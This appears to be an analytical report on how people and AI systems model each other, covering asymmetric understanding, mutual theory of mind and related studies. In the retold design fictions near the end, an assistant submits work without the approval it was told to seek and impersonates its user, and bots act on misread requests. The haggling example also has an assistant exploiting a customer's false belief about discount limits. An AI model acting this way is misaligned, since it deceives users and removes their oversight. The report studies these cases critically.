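# When AI Systems Understand People Better Than People Understand AI Systems

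## What it means for people and AI systems to model each other

When a person uses an AI system such as a chatbot, each side works from some picture of the other. The system's replies depend on what it represents about the person: how old she seems, how much she already knows, what she is after. Her next message depends on what she believes about the system, for instance whether it remembers last week's conversation or will give the same answer twice. Psychologists, computer scientists and lately economists study these pictures as *models*, a model of someone being whatever allows one party to anticipate that someone. (The word does double duty in this field. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it may contain a model of its user.)

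Much of this research stems from the worry that AI systems may come to predict and read people far better than people can predict or read them. People would then bargain with, rely on and supervise systems that anticipate them well but that they keep misjudging. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) called this condition asymmetric understanding, defined it formally, and treated it as an adverse scenario to prepare for.

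### Theory of mind

The underlying idea comes from research on apes. The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978) used the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute states such as wanting, knowing or believing to oneself and others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe beliefs or wishes directly, and because inferences about them yield predictions of behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas, then froze the picture and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as stepping onto a box. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came on one problem, in which a box weighed down with cement blocks stood in the way.

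Premack and Woodruff did not treat the score as proof, because Sarah might have recognised a familiar sequence and supplied the next step, or picked what she would have done in the actor's place. The same doubt applies to AI systems, where it is harder to remove. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) distinguishes the behavioural level, which an observer can see, from the mechanistic level, the process that produced the behaviour. Someone who opens a door for a colleague may have thought about what the colleague wants or may do it out of habit, and an observer cannot tell which. The paper also describes a program that learned the negotiation game Coloured Trails from records of human play. Using only statistical patterns, it did about as well as an earlier program built to reason about its opponent's mind.

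"Theory of mind", said of an AI system, is best taken as a description of its performance. The system answers questions about beliefs, goals and feelings, or anticipates behaviour, as it would if it had attributed those states to someone. Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI*, arguing that researchers who test AI systems for theory of mind are observing only behavioural prediction. This report does not need to settle that dispute, because a sales program that guesses the most a customer will pay costs her the same money whether or not there is any experience behind the guess.

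A network trained only to predict the next word can pick up information about people, because what people write depends on what they believe and want. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believes one set of statements, a second type believes a different set, and a third believes everything in both. Each article has a single author, and no article is labelled. The encyclopedia contradicts itself, but each article follows its author's beliefs, so predicting the rest of an article well requires inferring the author's type from the opening. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A simple classifier could identify the author type from the network's internal state early in an article with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set that state to the average for the first type, the network produced that type's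 statements 89 per cent of the time. Real text is messier, but he cites a similar experiment from 2017, in which a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings, developed a single neuron that distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. A chatbot's user is also an author, because the user's messages are part of the text that the network continues.

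### Four models in one haggle

Suppose a customer wants a washing machine that a retailer lists at $640. The retailer has set its chat assistant to go no lower than $560. She mentions to the assistant that her old machine flooded the kitchen. A few messages later, she says another shop sells the new machine for less and asks for $550.

The assistant's *user model* might represent that she needs a machine this week, that the other shop's price may be a bluff, and that she would settle at around $600. A user model is whatever an AI system, or the company running it, represents about a particular person, whether stored or inferred during the conversation.

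Her *mental model of the AI* is what she believes about how the assistant works, what it can do and what it will do next. She thinks it is a script that gives the same fixed discount to anyone who asks three times, and that it cannot look up prices elsewhere. These beliefs guide how she haggles, even though they may all be wrong.

Then she remembers the flood and thinks it must have made her look desperate, so she adds that there is no rush, since she can do her washing at her sister's. She is using a *second-order model*, her model of the assistant's model of her. The assistant can have one too. If it represents that she thinks it is a script with a fixed discount, it can offer $610 and call that the last discount available, which works only on a customer who believes such a limit exists.

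Each of the four can fail on its own. For example, she might be right about the discount but have no idea how much the flood revealed. All four also change with every message, which is the starting point of a framework called mutual theory of mind.

Formal work has mostly stopped at the first two. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) sets out a scheme that includes the AI agent's model of the human, the human's model of the AI agent, and each party's view of itself and of the task. It mentions deeper nesting but sets it aside, on the grounds that people seldom reason through many levels and most existing systems avoid it. Premack and Woodruff had already remarked that about four steps of "Mary knows that John thinks" make people uncomfortable. But a single step of nesting is enough for haggling, and it is hard to describe a bluff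 without one, because a bluffer tries to influence how the other side sees them.

Zahedi and colleagues also noticed that, in the work they surveyed, designers took for granted that an AI system's model of a person matched her model of herself when the system used it to decide what to tell her about her own task. That could easily be false in the washing-machine case, because she knows whether the sister exists and the system may not.

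### Who holds the user model, and who models the AI

In the retailer's case, there could be three separate holders of information about the customer, and correcting what one holds would not necessarily correct what the others hold. People overlook this when they ask what "the AI" knows about them as if there were one file.

Within a conversation, the language model itself holds the user model, without a written record, as patterns in its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes the user's messages. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes classifiers that read the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that such patterns also affect what the system does. It presents a method that reads what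 a language model represents about its user and writes a changed version back in. When the researchers changed the user's represented intent but kept the request word for word the same, the model's decision to refuse or comply changed. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these patterns than a classifier alone can give, since a classifier may pick up information that the network never uses.

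*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tested whether language models could uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation. They generally could, though success varied a good deal with the task. Another AI model played the user in those tests, so the result is weaker evidence about people than it seems, because people contradict themselves and lose patience.

Stored memory, by contrast, outlasts the conversation, often as plain text, and the system reads it again next time. If the assistant saved a note reading "urgent, price-sensitive", it would read that note again when the customer came back in the spring for a dryer. The nearest evidence comes from recommendation systems. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined short written profiles of users and found that editing a profile moved the model's internal representation of the user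 smoothly in a consistent direction, so a person who can edit the text has some control. But a profile that is easy to read and edit can still fail to capture what the person likes. The profiles fell into groups by their wording rather than by people's tastes, and across 1,500 users whose favourite genre the researchers knew from their reviews, the groups matched the genres no better than chance.

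The company's profile of her covers more than the chat. It might contain her past orders and returns, her address, and the repair visit she booked last week for the machine that leaked. The assistant may see all of this or none of it, depending on how the retailer built the service. Telling the assistant that there is no rush might change what the language model infers, but it wouldn't remove the repair booking from her profile, and a separate pricing system could have used that booking to set the $560 floor before the chat began.

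How well people understand AI systems depends on who they are. An ordinary user has only the system's replies and her experience with other people to go on. Yin and colleagues describe the usual result as anthropomorphism, in which people credit the system with mental states it does not have. For example, a customer who stops asking questions because the assistant "sounded annoyed" is applying assumptions that work for shopkeepers but not for AI systems.

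An expert user has the same access but better habits. She knows that a system's account of its own reasoning is, as Brunnermeier puts it, "another model output", and may not describe the computation behind the answer. He recommends checking such accounts by varying the inputs, testing behaviour or examining the internal mechanism. An expert can do a fair amount of the varying and testing in an ordinary chat window by starting a new conversation, leaving out the flood and seeing whether the price changes.

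Examining the mechanism requires a developer's access or an open model. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how one open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, answers questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. Their method picked out 257 neurons for that question. From these they selected by hand 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named state capitals, but of other states. Chatting with the model would not have revealed how it produces the answer. Even for a question with a one-word answer, the tracing took specialists a good deal of work, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They report that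 a later, automated version of the method substantially reduces this problem. An open-ended exchange, such as haggling over a washing machine, would be much harder to trace.

Whoever runs a network can use methods that read its model of a user from its activations, but a customer cannot apply those methods through a chat window. A retailer running its own model could in principle see what the assistant has inferred about a customer, while she can only guess.

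### Predicting, explaining and influencing

Predicting people, reading them and controlling them are separate abilities, and a system can have one without the others. People who worry about this imbalance can easily move from talking about systems that "predict" and "read" people to talking about systems that control them.

*Predicting* someone means correctly anticipating what they will do next. Van der Meulen and colleagues give the example of Maia, a chess program that learned from human games and imitates players at a chosen level of skill. In positions with several sensible moves, it predicts the human player's choice about half the time. It does this by learning what people of that strength tend to do, without representing what the player is thinking.

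*Explaining* someone's behaviour means saying why they did it. Premack later asked whether the ape uses states of mind "to predict and explain" what another does, as quoted in *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001). Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, thought that researchers had relied too heavily on prediction, and proposed experiments that give the animal a chance to look for an explanation when somebody behaves oddly. Language models show a related gap. Yin and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4 got about 90 per cent of theory-of-mind questions right, but only about 50 per cent when it had to predict behaviour and about 15 per cent when it had to judge it. GPT-4 is old now, and these figures should not be applied to current systems, but they do show that a model can correctly say what somebody believes without correctly predicting what that person will do.

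People can also predict what an AI system will do without being able to explain it. Brunnermeier notes that engineers can record everything that passes through a neural network and still lack a faithful account of why it made a complex decision. Someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected may learn which change would have reversed the outcome. That helps with the next application but doesn't necessarily reveal how the system reached its decision.

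*Influencing* someone means changing what they believe or do. Zahedi and colleagues distinguish an agent that takes the other's beliefs into account when it acts from one that acts in order to mould those beliefs. An agent can mould beliefs through its behaviour as well as its words. Influence does not require a detailed model of the person. A banner announcing that a sale ends at midnight influences many shoppers the shop knows nothing about. And being able to predict what someone will do may not bring any influence over them. If the assistant's user model correctly represents that this customer will walk away from any price above $550, the retailer can foresee the lost sale but, with a minimum price of $560, can do nothing to prevent it.

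A good user model can make customers easier to influence by showing which of them the midnight banner will hurry and which it will annoy. The size of this effect has to be measured separately, because a high score on a prediction test does not show it. The customer also has some influence over the assistant, even though she cannot explain it and predicts it poorly. For example, her remark about her sister might bring the offer down from $610 to $580.

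## What counts as asymmetric understanding

The customer and the shop's assistant each anticipate the other with some success, so we need a standard for saying that one understands the other *better*. Brunnermeier presented one to central bankers in August 2026. It consists of two definitions, the first of what it means to understand something and the second of when two parties understand each other unequally.

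### Understanding is relative to a question

Under Definition 1, someone understands a phenomenon, relative to a question, if no amount of correct underlying detail would change the answer that their picture of the world gives to that question. Economists call this underlying detail a microfoundation. A shopkeeper deciding how many umbrellas to stock for a wet weekend doesn't need to know the physics of clouds or the brain chemistry of her customers, because neither would change her order.

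Brunnermeier's more precise version divides a question into the quantity to find, the interventions under which the answer has to remain valid, and the tolerance within which two answers count as the same. In the washing-machine case, the quantity might be the highest price the customer would pay. The interventions might include a rival cutting its price and the assistant warning that stock is low. The tolerance might be $10. Call the retailer's picture of her M, and call any correct but more detailed picture M′. The retailer understands her on this question if, for every such M′ and every intervention i on the list,

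|a(M, i) − a(M′, i)| ≤ ε

where a is the answer and ε is the tolerance. Suppose M puts her limit at $600, and a fuller picture that included her sister's washing machine would put it at $595. That is close enough. But if the fuller picture would put her limit at $540 once a rival cut its price, and M would still put it at $600, then the retailer does not understand her on this question, even if $600 was exactly right on the day.

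Understanding differs from successful prediction because it includes knowing how people respond to interventions. Brunnermeier incorporates the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's point that patterns estimated under one policy can break down when the policy changes, because people adjust to the new one. For example, a retailer may know from its records that most customers accept the third offer. It can forecast sales well from that pattern until shoppers learn about it and start waiting for a fourth.

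Under Definition 1, someone can understand a thing without having a picture of it that is true at every level of detail. Tests can show that a person doesn't understand, but they can't prove that the person does, because some further correct detail could always overturn the answer.

### Asymmetry has a direction

Definition 2 applies this standard to two parties, A and B. Understanding between them is asymmetric for a class of questions if A understands how B will respond to the relevant situations and interventions, but B's best available picture of A fails the test in Definition 1, so B systematically misreads A.

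Brunnermeier rejects a stricter version as too demanding because it would require the first party to understand everything the second understands and more. Under the weaker version, an AI system can be ahead of a person on one class of questions and behind on another. Brunnermeier's slides for the talk omit this qualification, stating only that AI understands how humans understand things and not vice versa.

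He gives two reasons to expect AI systems to have the advantage. Language models learn from a vast body of human writing, much of it from institutions that have to document and explain what they do. And systems that learn by trial and error can find strategies that no human has demonstrated. But people have a good deal of local, current and private knowledge that never reaches the training data. Neither reason measures whether the asymmetry exists or how large it is.

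### Why opacity is not enough

Brunnermeier holds that an unexplainable decision rule is necessary but not sufficient for asymmetric understanding, though people often assume that an AI system nobody can explain must have the advantage.

Asymmetric understanding requires that nobody can translate the system's decision rule into terms people can use. Once people have an adequate translation, they stop misreading the system and can anticipate it, so the asymmetry ends.

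Opacity is not sufficient for asymmetric understanding, because the opaque party must also understand the other. A shop assistant program might pick each quote at random between $560 and $640, whatever the customer writes. The customer cannot predict the next quote, and nobody can give her a reason why it was $583 and not $611. But the program doesn't predict anything about her either, so it has no advantage in understanding. She may even understand it better than it understands her, because after enough tries she could estimate that the quotes average about $600. Learning more about how the program generates random numbers would not change that estimate much.

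People can also manage without an explanation when behaviour is stable, as doctors did with aspirin for some seventy years. Rules of thumb based on results work for a drug because it does not change in response to what people learn about it, but an AI agent may. If customers discover that the assistant gives way on the third request, and the system then learns to hold firm with anyone who asks three times, the rule misleads the people who rely on it. Brunnermeier therefore adds two conditions to opacity: the system must understand the other party, and its adaptive or strategic behaviour must defeat the rules of thumb that people would otherwise use in place of an explanation.

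### Move 37

Brunnermeier's main example is a game of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its thirty-seventh move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, according to Google DeepMind (2026), the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Brunnermeier argues that both halves of Definition 2 held when AlphaGo made the move, because AlphaGo understood the game and the experts misread the move. The asymmetry disappeared once the commentators understood the move's logic.

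The example fits the definition less neatly than he suggests. Definition 2 is about understanding the other party's *responses*, which is different from judging a board position correctly. AlphaGo had some model of human play, since it first learned from expert games. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, but knowing that a move is rare requires much less than understanding Lee. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that Google DeepMind gives the same odds, and it helped him win. If those odds reflect AlphaGo's predictions of Lee's play, it failed to anticipate him in a position that mattered. That means only that each side could surprise the other, not that Lee understood AlphaGo.

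The example better illustrates how such a gap closes. Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, recalls that Go players around the world have since used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. But knowing why move 37 was good does not tell a player what the program will do in another position, so the asymmetry may remain for other questions after it ends for one.

Brunnermeier uses a stronger and a weaker notion of asymmetric understanding. His introduction describes a party who cannot "even in principle" interpret the other's decision rule, while Definition 2 requires only that her best *available* picture fail. The experts who studied move 37 fit only the weaker notion, because they eventually worked the move out. The weaker notion is also more useful, because researchers can test what people can predict now but not what they could never learn.

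A dog and its owner come closer to the stronger notion. The owner knows that the dog will hide under the bed when she brings out the travel crate, and the dog knows from her shoes when a walk is coming. On the usual evening walk, neither has much of an advantage. But on an unfamiliar outing, such as a drive past the park to the vet, she can still predict the dog while it misreads her. It expects the park because most car rides end there, and no explanation will give it the idea of a vaccination. The asymmetry doesn't by itself make the dog worse off, since she is taking it to the vet for its own good.

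### Hidden facts, deeper reasoning and greater power

Most of the retailer's advantage in the haggle is asymmetric information, a much more familiar problem. The customer doesn't know that the minimum price is $560, but she knows what a minimum price is, so telling her the figure would close the gap. Brunnermeier gives the example of two traders who disagree about the next interest-rate decision because they have seen different data, though each knows what the other means by a rise. Disclosure, monitoring and contracts help with such gaps because they rely on terms that both sides share. With an AI agent, the decision rule itself may be hidden, and there may be no sentence that conveys it.

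Economists also study *unawareness*, in which a possibility never occurs to someone. Brunnermeier considers this work particularly close to his idea. The customer may never have considered that the repair visit she booked could affect the price she is offered. But she would understand this as soon as someone told her, so a one-sentence explanation would close this gap too. When an AI system gains an advantage over a person, it makes sense to check first whether it simply had more facts.

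Level-k reasoning is harder to separate from asymmetric understanding. The term comes from games in which players reason to different depths. In a well-known example, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, picks 33. A player who expects the others to pick 33 picks 22. Only the player who picks 22 has anticipated the other.

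Brunnermeier accepts that such a pair meets both halves of Definition 2, but he calls their situation asymmetric thinking under symmetric understanding, because both players know the rules, the prize and the chain of reasoning, and one has followed the chain further. He argues that if AlphaGo had merely looked a few steps further along familiar lines, experts would have recognised the logic of move 37 as soon as they traced it.

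If level-k reasoning meets Definition 2 but does not count as asymmetric understanding, the definition needs another condition. The obvious candidate is that the weaker party could not catch up just by following the other's reasoning using concepts she already has. The player who picked 33 can catch up this way in a few seconds. The Go experts needed longer and had to revise their idea of a good move, and the dog will never catch up. With this condition added, asymmetric understanding comes in degrees.

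Unequal understanding is different from unequal power, just as prediction is different from influence. A retailer that refuses to haggle and charges everyone $640 has power over its customers without understanding any of them. Better understanding can become power, as Brunnermeier fears it will when AI traders face central banks, but showing this requires a separate argument about what the better predictor can do with its predictions.

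Two parties may also be equally bad at reading each other. Brunnermeier describes two AI traders that cannot interpret each other and calls this mutual non-understanding. A person and a chatbot could be in the same position if, for instance, the chatbot mistook her joke for a complaint and she mistook its apology for a promise of a refund.

*Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (Valovy, 2025), a dissertation on how software developers work with AI, uses a similar phrase, "asymmetric theory of mind", for something else. It means that developers treat AI systems as though they had minds, although in Valovy's view the systems have no genuine mental states to model. One senior developer told him that he knew Claude did not really think about his code but still caught himself explaining things to it as if it needed to follow his reasoning. Valovy's asymmetry concerns whether the AI system has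 a mind, while Brunnermeier's concerns who anticipates whom, and these are separate questions. Another participant estimated that ChatGPT succeeded about 80 per cent of the time when prompted in English and 50 per cent in Slovak. If that estimate is right, it helps her predict the system whether or not the system has a mind.

### A rough measure

Brunnermeier leaves the measurement of asymmetric understanding, domain by domain, to future research. A simple formula, which is not his and serves only as an illustration, shows what a comparison would involve:

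skill = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Skill is 0 for predictions no better than chance and 1 for predictions that are always right. Suppose the assistant predicts whether the customer will accept or reject an offer and is right 80 per cent of the time, while the customer predicts whether the assistant will accept or reject her offers and is right 60 per cent of the time. With two equally likely answers, chance is 50 per cent, so the assistant's skill is 0.6 and the customer's is 0.2, a gap of 0.4 in the assistant's favour.

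The correction for chance matters because some questions are easier to guess. Being right 60 per cent of the time with four equally likely answers gives a skill of about 0.47, more than twice her score. When the answers are not equally likely, the baseline can be much higher. If nine in ten customers reject a first offer, a program that always predicts rejection is right 90 per cent of the time without any information about individual customers, so the baseline is 90 per cent.

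On other questions, the gap may favour the customer. Suppose the retailer publishes its rules on returns, and the assistant applies them. A customer who has read the rules might predict the assistant's decisions with 95 per cent accuracy on a set of cases, half of them acceptable, for a skill of 0.9. The assistant might predict whether customers who are thinking of returning a machine will do so with only 60 per cent accuracy, for a skill of 0.2, because the decision depends on information it doesn't have, such as how loud the machine is at night. The gap is now 0.7 in the customer's favour. These numbers are invented, but they show why a single score for "how well AI understands people" would mislead. Averaging this case with the haggle would put the customer slightly ahead, even though the assistant is ahead in the haggle and the customer is far ahead on returns.

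Even a large gap in skill would not establish asymmetric understanding, because Definition 1 requires predictions to stay accurate after an intervention, and accuracy on ordinary cases does not show that they would. The assistant's 80 per cent might come from a week when everyone was shopping in a sale. For a better test, the retailer could tell half of the customers that the assistant's first offer is never its last, then check whether its predictions for them were still as good. If they were, the retailer could try other interventions.

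A low score can reflect ignorance rather than systematic misreading. A customer who guesses at random scores zero, while one who is sure that the assistant always gives in on the third request will keep making the same mistake and could score below zero. The commentators who took move 37 for a mistake were applying patterns that had worked for years. A respectable average can hide this kind of error if someone predicts routine cases correctly and goes wrong mainly when money is at stake. A useful test would therefore need to report the direction of the errors and the cases in which they occur, as well as their number.

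### Rajan's doubts

Saphir, who covered the symposium for Reuters, described Brunnermeier's paper as heavy on philosophy and reported that the central bankers there were more concerned with nearer questions. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, praised the paper but raised two doubts about the idea itself. (He also asked whether people will face AI systems alone or with AI of their own.)

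Rajan doubts that humans are less prone than AI to misalignment and a lack of explainability. A bank cannot inspect a trader's brain, and traders can lie. Brunnermeier's own paper lists three rogue traders, at Barings, Société Générale and UBS, who deceived their employers. Brunnermeier's best reply is that people can anticipate one another without modeling billions of neurons. Over centuries of dealing with one another, they have learned how much detail a given question needs, but they have not yet learned this for AI agents.

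That is a good reply, but it makes the asymmetry depend partly on experience, which people can acquire. They may struggle to keep up, because an AI agent's behaviour can change with its instructions, retraining and setting. Experience with one system may also not carry over to another. Rajan asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant. ChatGPT changed a few phrases, Claude rewrote the verse, and Gemini turned it into two sentences of prose. He used the results to argue that varied systems are less likely to act in unison, but that variety also makes it harder for a person to learn what "AI" will do.

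He also doubts that asymmetric understanding would make the world *qualitatively* different, given how complicated the world and the people in it already are. Finance has long had ways of dealing with parties that nobody fully understands. A lender can demand collateral from a borrower whose plans it does not understand, and a regulator can limit how much any one firm may borrow without having to explain the firm's decisions.

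Rajan has the stronger case on this point. Brunnermeier shows how a difference in kind could arise, but his clearest example is a gap that experts closed, and he presents the rest as a scenario to prepare for. Still, collateral protects a lender only if it is large enough to cover the loss, and the lender can't set the amount without some idea of what could go wrong. Rajan himself wonders whether the real concern is that AI will operate in ways nobody has thought of yet.

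## Mutual theory of mind between people and AI systems

Brunnermeier's definitions compare two parties at one moment, but in a conversation each party's picture of the other keeps changing, partly because of what the other does. *Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) offers a framework for studying that process. Much of Wang and Goel's work concerns AI agents in online courses, where a student may deal with the same agent for a whole term.

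The framework has three elements. An *interpretation* is one party's belief about what the other is thinking, which can include what the other thinks about the first party. *Feedback* is what a party says or does based on its interpretation. *Mutuality* means that each party's feedback shapes the other's interpretation, so a mistake on one side can spread to the other. For example, people who believe that a chatbot can't follow complicated language send it simple commands. If the chatbot treats simple commands as a sign of simple needs, it gives simple answers, which seem to confirm the people's belief.

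### One conversation in three stages

Wang and Goel illustrate the framework with an agent that suggests classmates to online students based on their self-introductions. Suppose a student called Priya writes that she is a nurse, works nights, and becomes "a bit of a hermit" during term.

In the first stage, the AI system builds a model of the user. The agent models Priya as someone who prefers to work alone, and suggests one classmate she could email now and then.

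In the second stage, the user recognises how the system has interpreted her. Priya sees from the suggestion that the agent takes her for a loner. She also comes to think that it picks out single words such as "hermit", so she answers in keywords, "study group, Tuesday evenings".

In the third stage, the system revises its model. The agent now represents Priya as sociable but short of time, and looks for a group that meets on Tuesdays. Wang and Goel add that the system should tell the user about the revision. If the agent just gave another name, Priya couldn't tell whether it had understood her or moved on to the next person on a list. The agent would need a second-order model to also infer from her clipped reply that she takes it for a keyword search, and tell her that full sentences work better.

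### Estimating what students thought of Jill Watson

An earlier study, *Towards Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Interaction* (Wang, Saha and colleagues, 2021), tested whether an agent could build such a second-order model from the way people write. For ten weeks, an agent called Jill Watson answered questions about assignments and exams on the discussion forum of an online course with 376 students. It chose among replies that its designers had written from the syllabus and did not learn from the students. The researchers told the students how it worked only after the last survey.

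Students rated how humanlike, intelligent and likeable they found the agent Jill Watson in six surveys, two weeks apart. Ratings fell from the first survey, which recorded their expectations, to the second. After that, ratings of humanlikeness and intelligence changed significantly even though the agent did not change, while likeability stayed about the same. The changes were modest, about a third of a standard deviation between the second and fifth surveys (as measured by Cohen's d).

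Wang and colleagues then matched the questions each student asked in a two-week block with the ratings the student gave at the end of it, producing 551 pairs. They used linear regression to estimate each rating from features of the language, controlling for the week and for how much the student usually wrote. Students who asked longer and more complex questions gave lower ratings on all three scales. Ratings were higher on all three when the question and Jill Watson's reply were closer in meaning. Positive wording was associated with higher ratings for intelligence and likeability, and more varied questions were associated with higher ratings for humanlikeness. The models accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in ratings of humanlikeness, 93 per cent for intelligence and 95 per cent for likeability.

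Those percentages are suspiciously high for opinions. Wang and colleagues don't report testing the models on students whose ratings weren't used to fit them. They also list no constant term among the coefficients. They may have just left it out of the paper, but the percentage for a model without one is usually calculated relative to zero rather than the average rating, which produces a high figure for almost any set of favourable ratings.

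Wang and colleagues may also have interpreted their readability result backwards. They conclude that students who asked easier-to-read questions thought better of Jill Watson. But they measured readability with the Coleman-Liau index, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, so a higher score means a harder text. Unless they reversed the scale, the result means that students who asked harder-to-read questions thought better of Jill Watson.

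The language features may also have reflected how well Jill Watson answered. One student asked it to predict what share of the class would get an A, and it replied with a link to the mid-course survey. Anyone who saw that exchange could guess that the agent's rating would fall, without knowing much about the student. Wang and colleagues suspect that wordy questions led to poor answers, but they make no causal claims. They analyzed the data afterwards, so Jill Watson never had an estimate of students' opinions to act on.

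### When the AI system gets the person wrong

Wang and Goel describe another study of the recognition stage. They interviewed 20 college students and ran a survey experiment with 198 more recruited through Prolific. Each participant read a personality description that supposedly came from an AI agent. The researchers had created it themselves, using what they knew of the participant's actual personality, and randomly assigned each person an accurate or deliberately inaccurate version. They recorded participants' opinions of the agent before and after reading the description.

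After reading a wrong description of themselves, some of those interviewed saw some truth in it, some blamed themselves for the error, and some forgave the agent. They explained how the agent worked by likening it to a machine, a human or something like magic, and could hold more than one of these views at once. How much people already knew about AI affected how their trust changed after a wrong description, though Wang and Goel do not say in which direction.

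People also accept predictions that have no basis. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants read fictitious AI predictions about their own behaviour and rated them valid, reliable and personalised. Belief in the predictions was more strongly associated with paranormal beliefs and a positive attitude to AI than with familiarity with AI.

This is a problem for the revision stage, in which the system depends on the user to correct it. If Priya accepts the agent's mistaken claim that she is a loner, the agent keeps the mistake and appears to have her agreement. But people are sometimes right to give way to an AI system. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), people compared their ratings of their own traits with an AI system's ratings, and could look at examples from their own communications. One participant who had said they didn't often make others laugh changed their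 mind after seeing the evidence. In 99 of 411 ratings, participants looked for a middle ground between their own view and the system's. A system can't determine from a concession alone whether someone has learned something about themselves or merely deferred to it, but examples at least give the person something to check.

### A shared kitchen

Even a correct model of a partner may not improve teamwork. *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game based on Overcooked, in which a person and an AI agent make burgers against the clock in a kitchen with narrow aisles. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In one version, the model regularly reviewed the game and wrote a short note on the player's habits, such as dealing with the most urgent orders first and starting with the bread. The agent used the note to plan its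 moves. In the other version, it played without these notes.

Everyone played three games with each version, without knowing which was which. Zhang and colleagues also divided the participants into four groups by who could send messages. They recruited 80 people and kept the data from 68. The table gives the average of the players' best scores.

| Who could send messages | Participants | Agent without the module | Agent with the module |
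|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 17 | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Person only | 17 | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 18 | 177.22 | 180.83 |

The module made no significant difference to the score, but it made people agree more strongly that the agent understood them (a Cohen's d of 0.34) and slightly more strongly that they understood the agent (0.18). So people can feel better understood by an AI system without the pair doing any better at the task.

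Teams in which both sides could send messages scored lowest, and teams without messages scored highest. Two-way messaging also led to more failures, such as missed orders and burning pans, than when only the person could send messages. The likely reason is that players moved their chef with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message. Most sent fewer than one message per game and watched what the agent did instead. This is good evidence about messaging during a fast manual task, but weak evidence about two-way communication when people have time to read and type.

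It is also unclear how much the module contributed. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a computer-controlled partner and reported that the average score rose significantly, from 115.5 points to 136. But each average comes from only ten games, and the scores varied so much that chance could well explain the difference. An agent with a better model of its partner might have changed the result, and language models have improved a great deal since 2024.

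### Simulated conversations

Wang also co-authored a much larger successor, *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), which uses no human participants. Language models played both the user and the assistant in its 23,400 conversations. The study classifies messages by who treats whom as having a mind. For example, a user who asks "What do you think?" treats the assistant as having one, and an assistant that begins "I think" presents itself as having one.

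Assistants presented themselves as having a mind 10.9 percentage points more often after a user had treated them that way, while users treated the assistant as having a mind only 2.1 points more often after it had presented itself that way. Part of the difference may reflect ordinary conversation, in which asking for someone's opinion invites a first-person answer.

The recognition stage appeared when Yan and colleagues gave the assistant a memory of five facts about the user that the user had not mentioned. In the second exchange, simulated users asked how the assistant knew these facts in 12.8 per cent of their messages, against 1.2 per cent asking such questions when it had no memory. On average, memory made simulated users treat the assistant as having a mind 3.2 points more often, but the effect was 9.2 points when GPT-6.1 Sol played the user and zero with OSim-8B, a model trained to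 simulate people. Because the results depend so much on which model plays the user, they can suggest what to test on people but cannot replace those tests. Yan and colleagues make the same point, and cite a study in which an AI system's characteristics mattered much more to real people than to simulated ones.

### How mismatched models cause harm

Researchers sometimes write short stories, known as design fictions, to think through a technology before it exists. *Expedient Assistance and Consequential Misunderstanding* (Weisz, Muller and colleagues, 2024) presents three about mutual theory of mind. The stories can't show how often anything goes wrong, but they help readers see which model is at fault when it does.

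In "Referral Roulette", Kelly wants help requesting a place for an employee on a programme called First Market Leverage. Several bots pass her along, each with its own user model, but she believes she is dealing with a single human-resources service. The bots pass on little of what she has said, and one mistakes the programme's initials, FML, for a type of leave. Kelly notices the error in time and says she doesn't want to go on leave, but the system never revises its model. The bot approves her leave anyway, and a security bot cuts off her computer access and orders her out of the building.

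In "Aim High, Stuart", an assistant called AimHigh has an accurate model of its user, a programmer named Stuart, and learns to write code just as he would. Stuart has told it that he wants to review its work, but when he is late back from the doctor, it submits the code without him and poses as him to his manager. He is relieved that the code is finished, then afraid because AimHigh acted without his approval, but the fear passes when he thinks of using AimHigh to work other jobs. He takes on more than a dozen, including one as a vice-president of product management, a field in which neither of them has any training. He loses everything because his own model of what AimHigh could do was wrong, and a better model of Stuart would not have prevented that.

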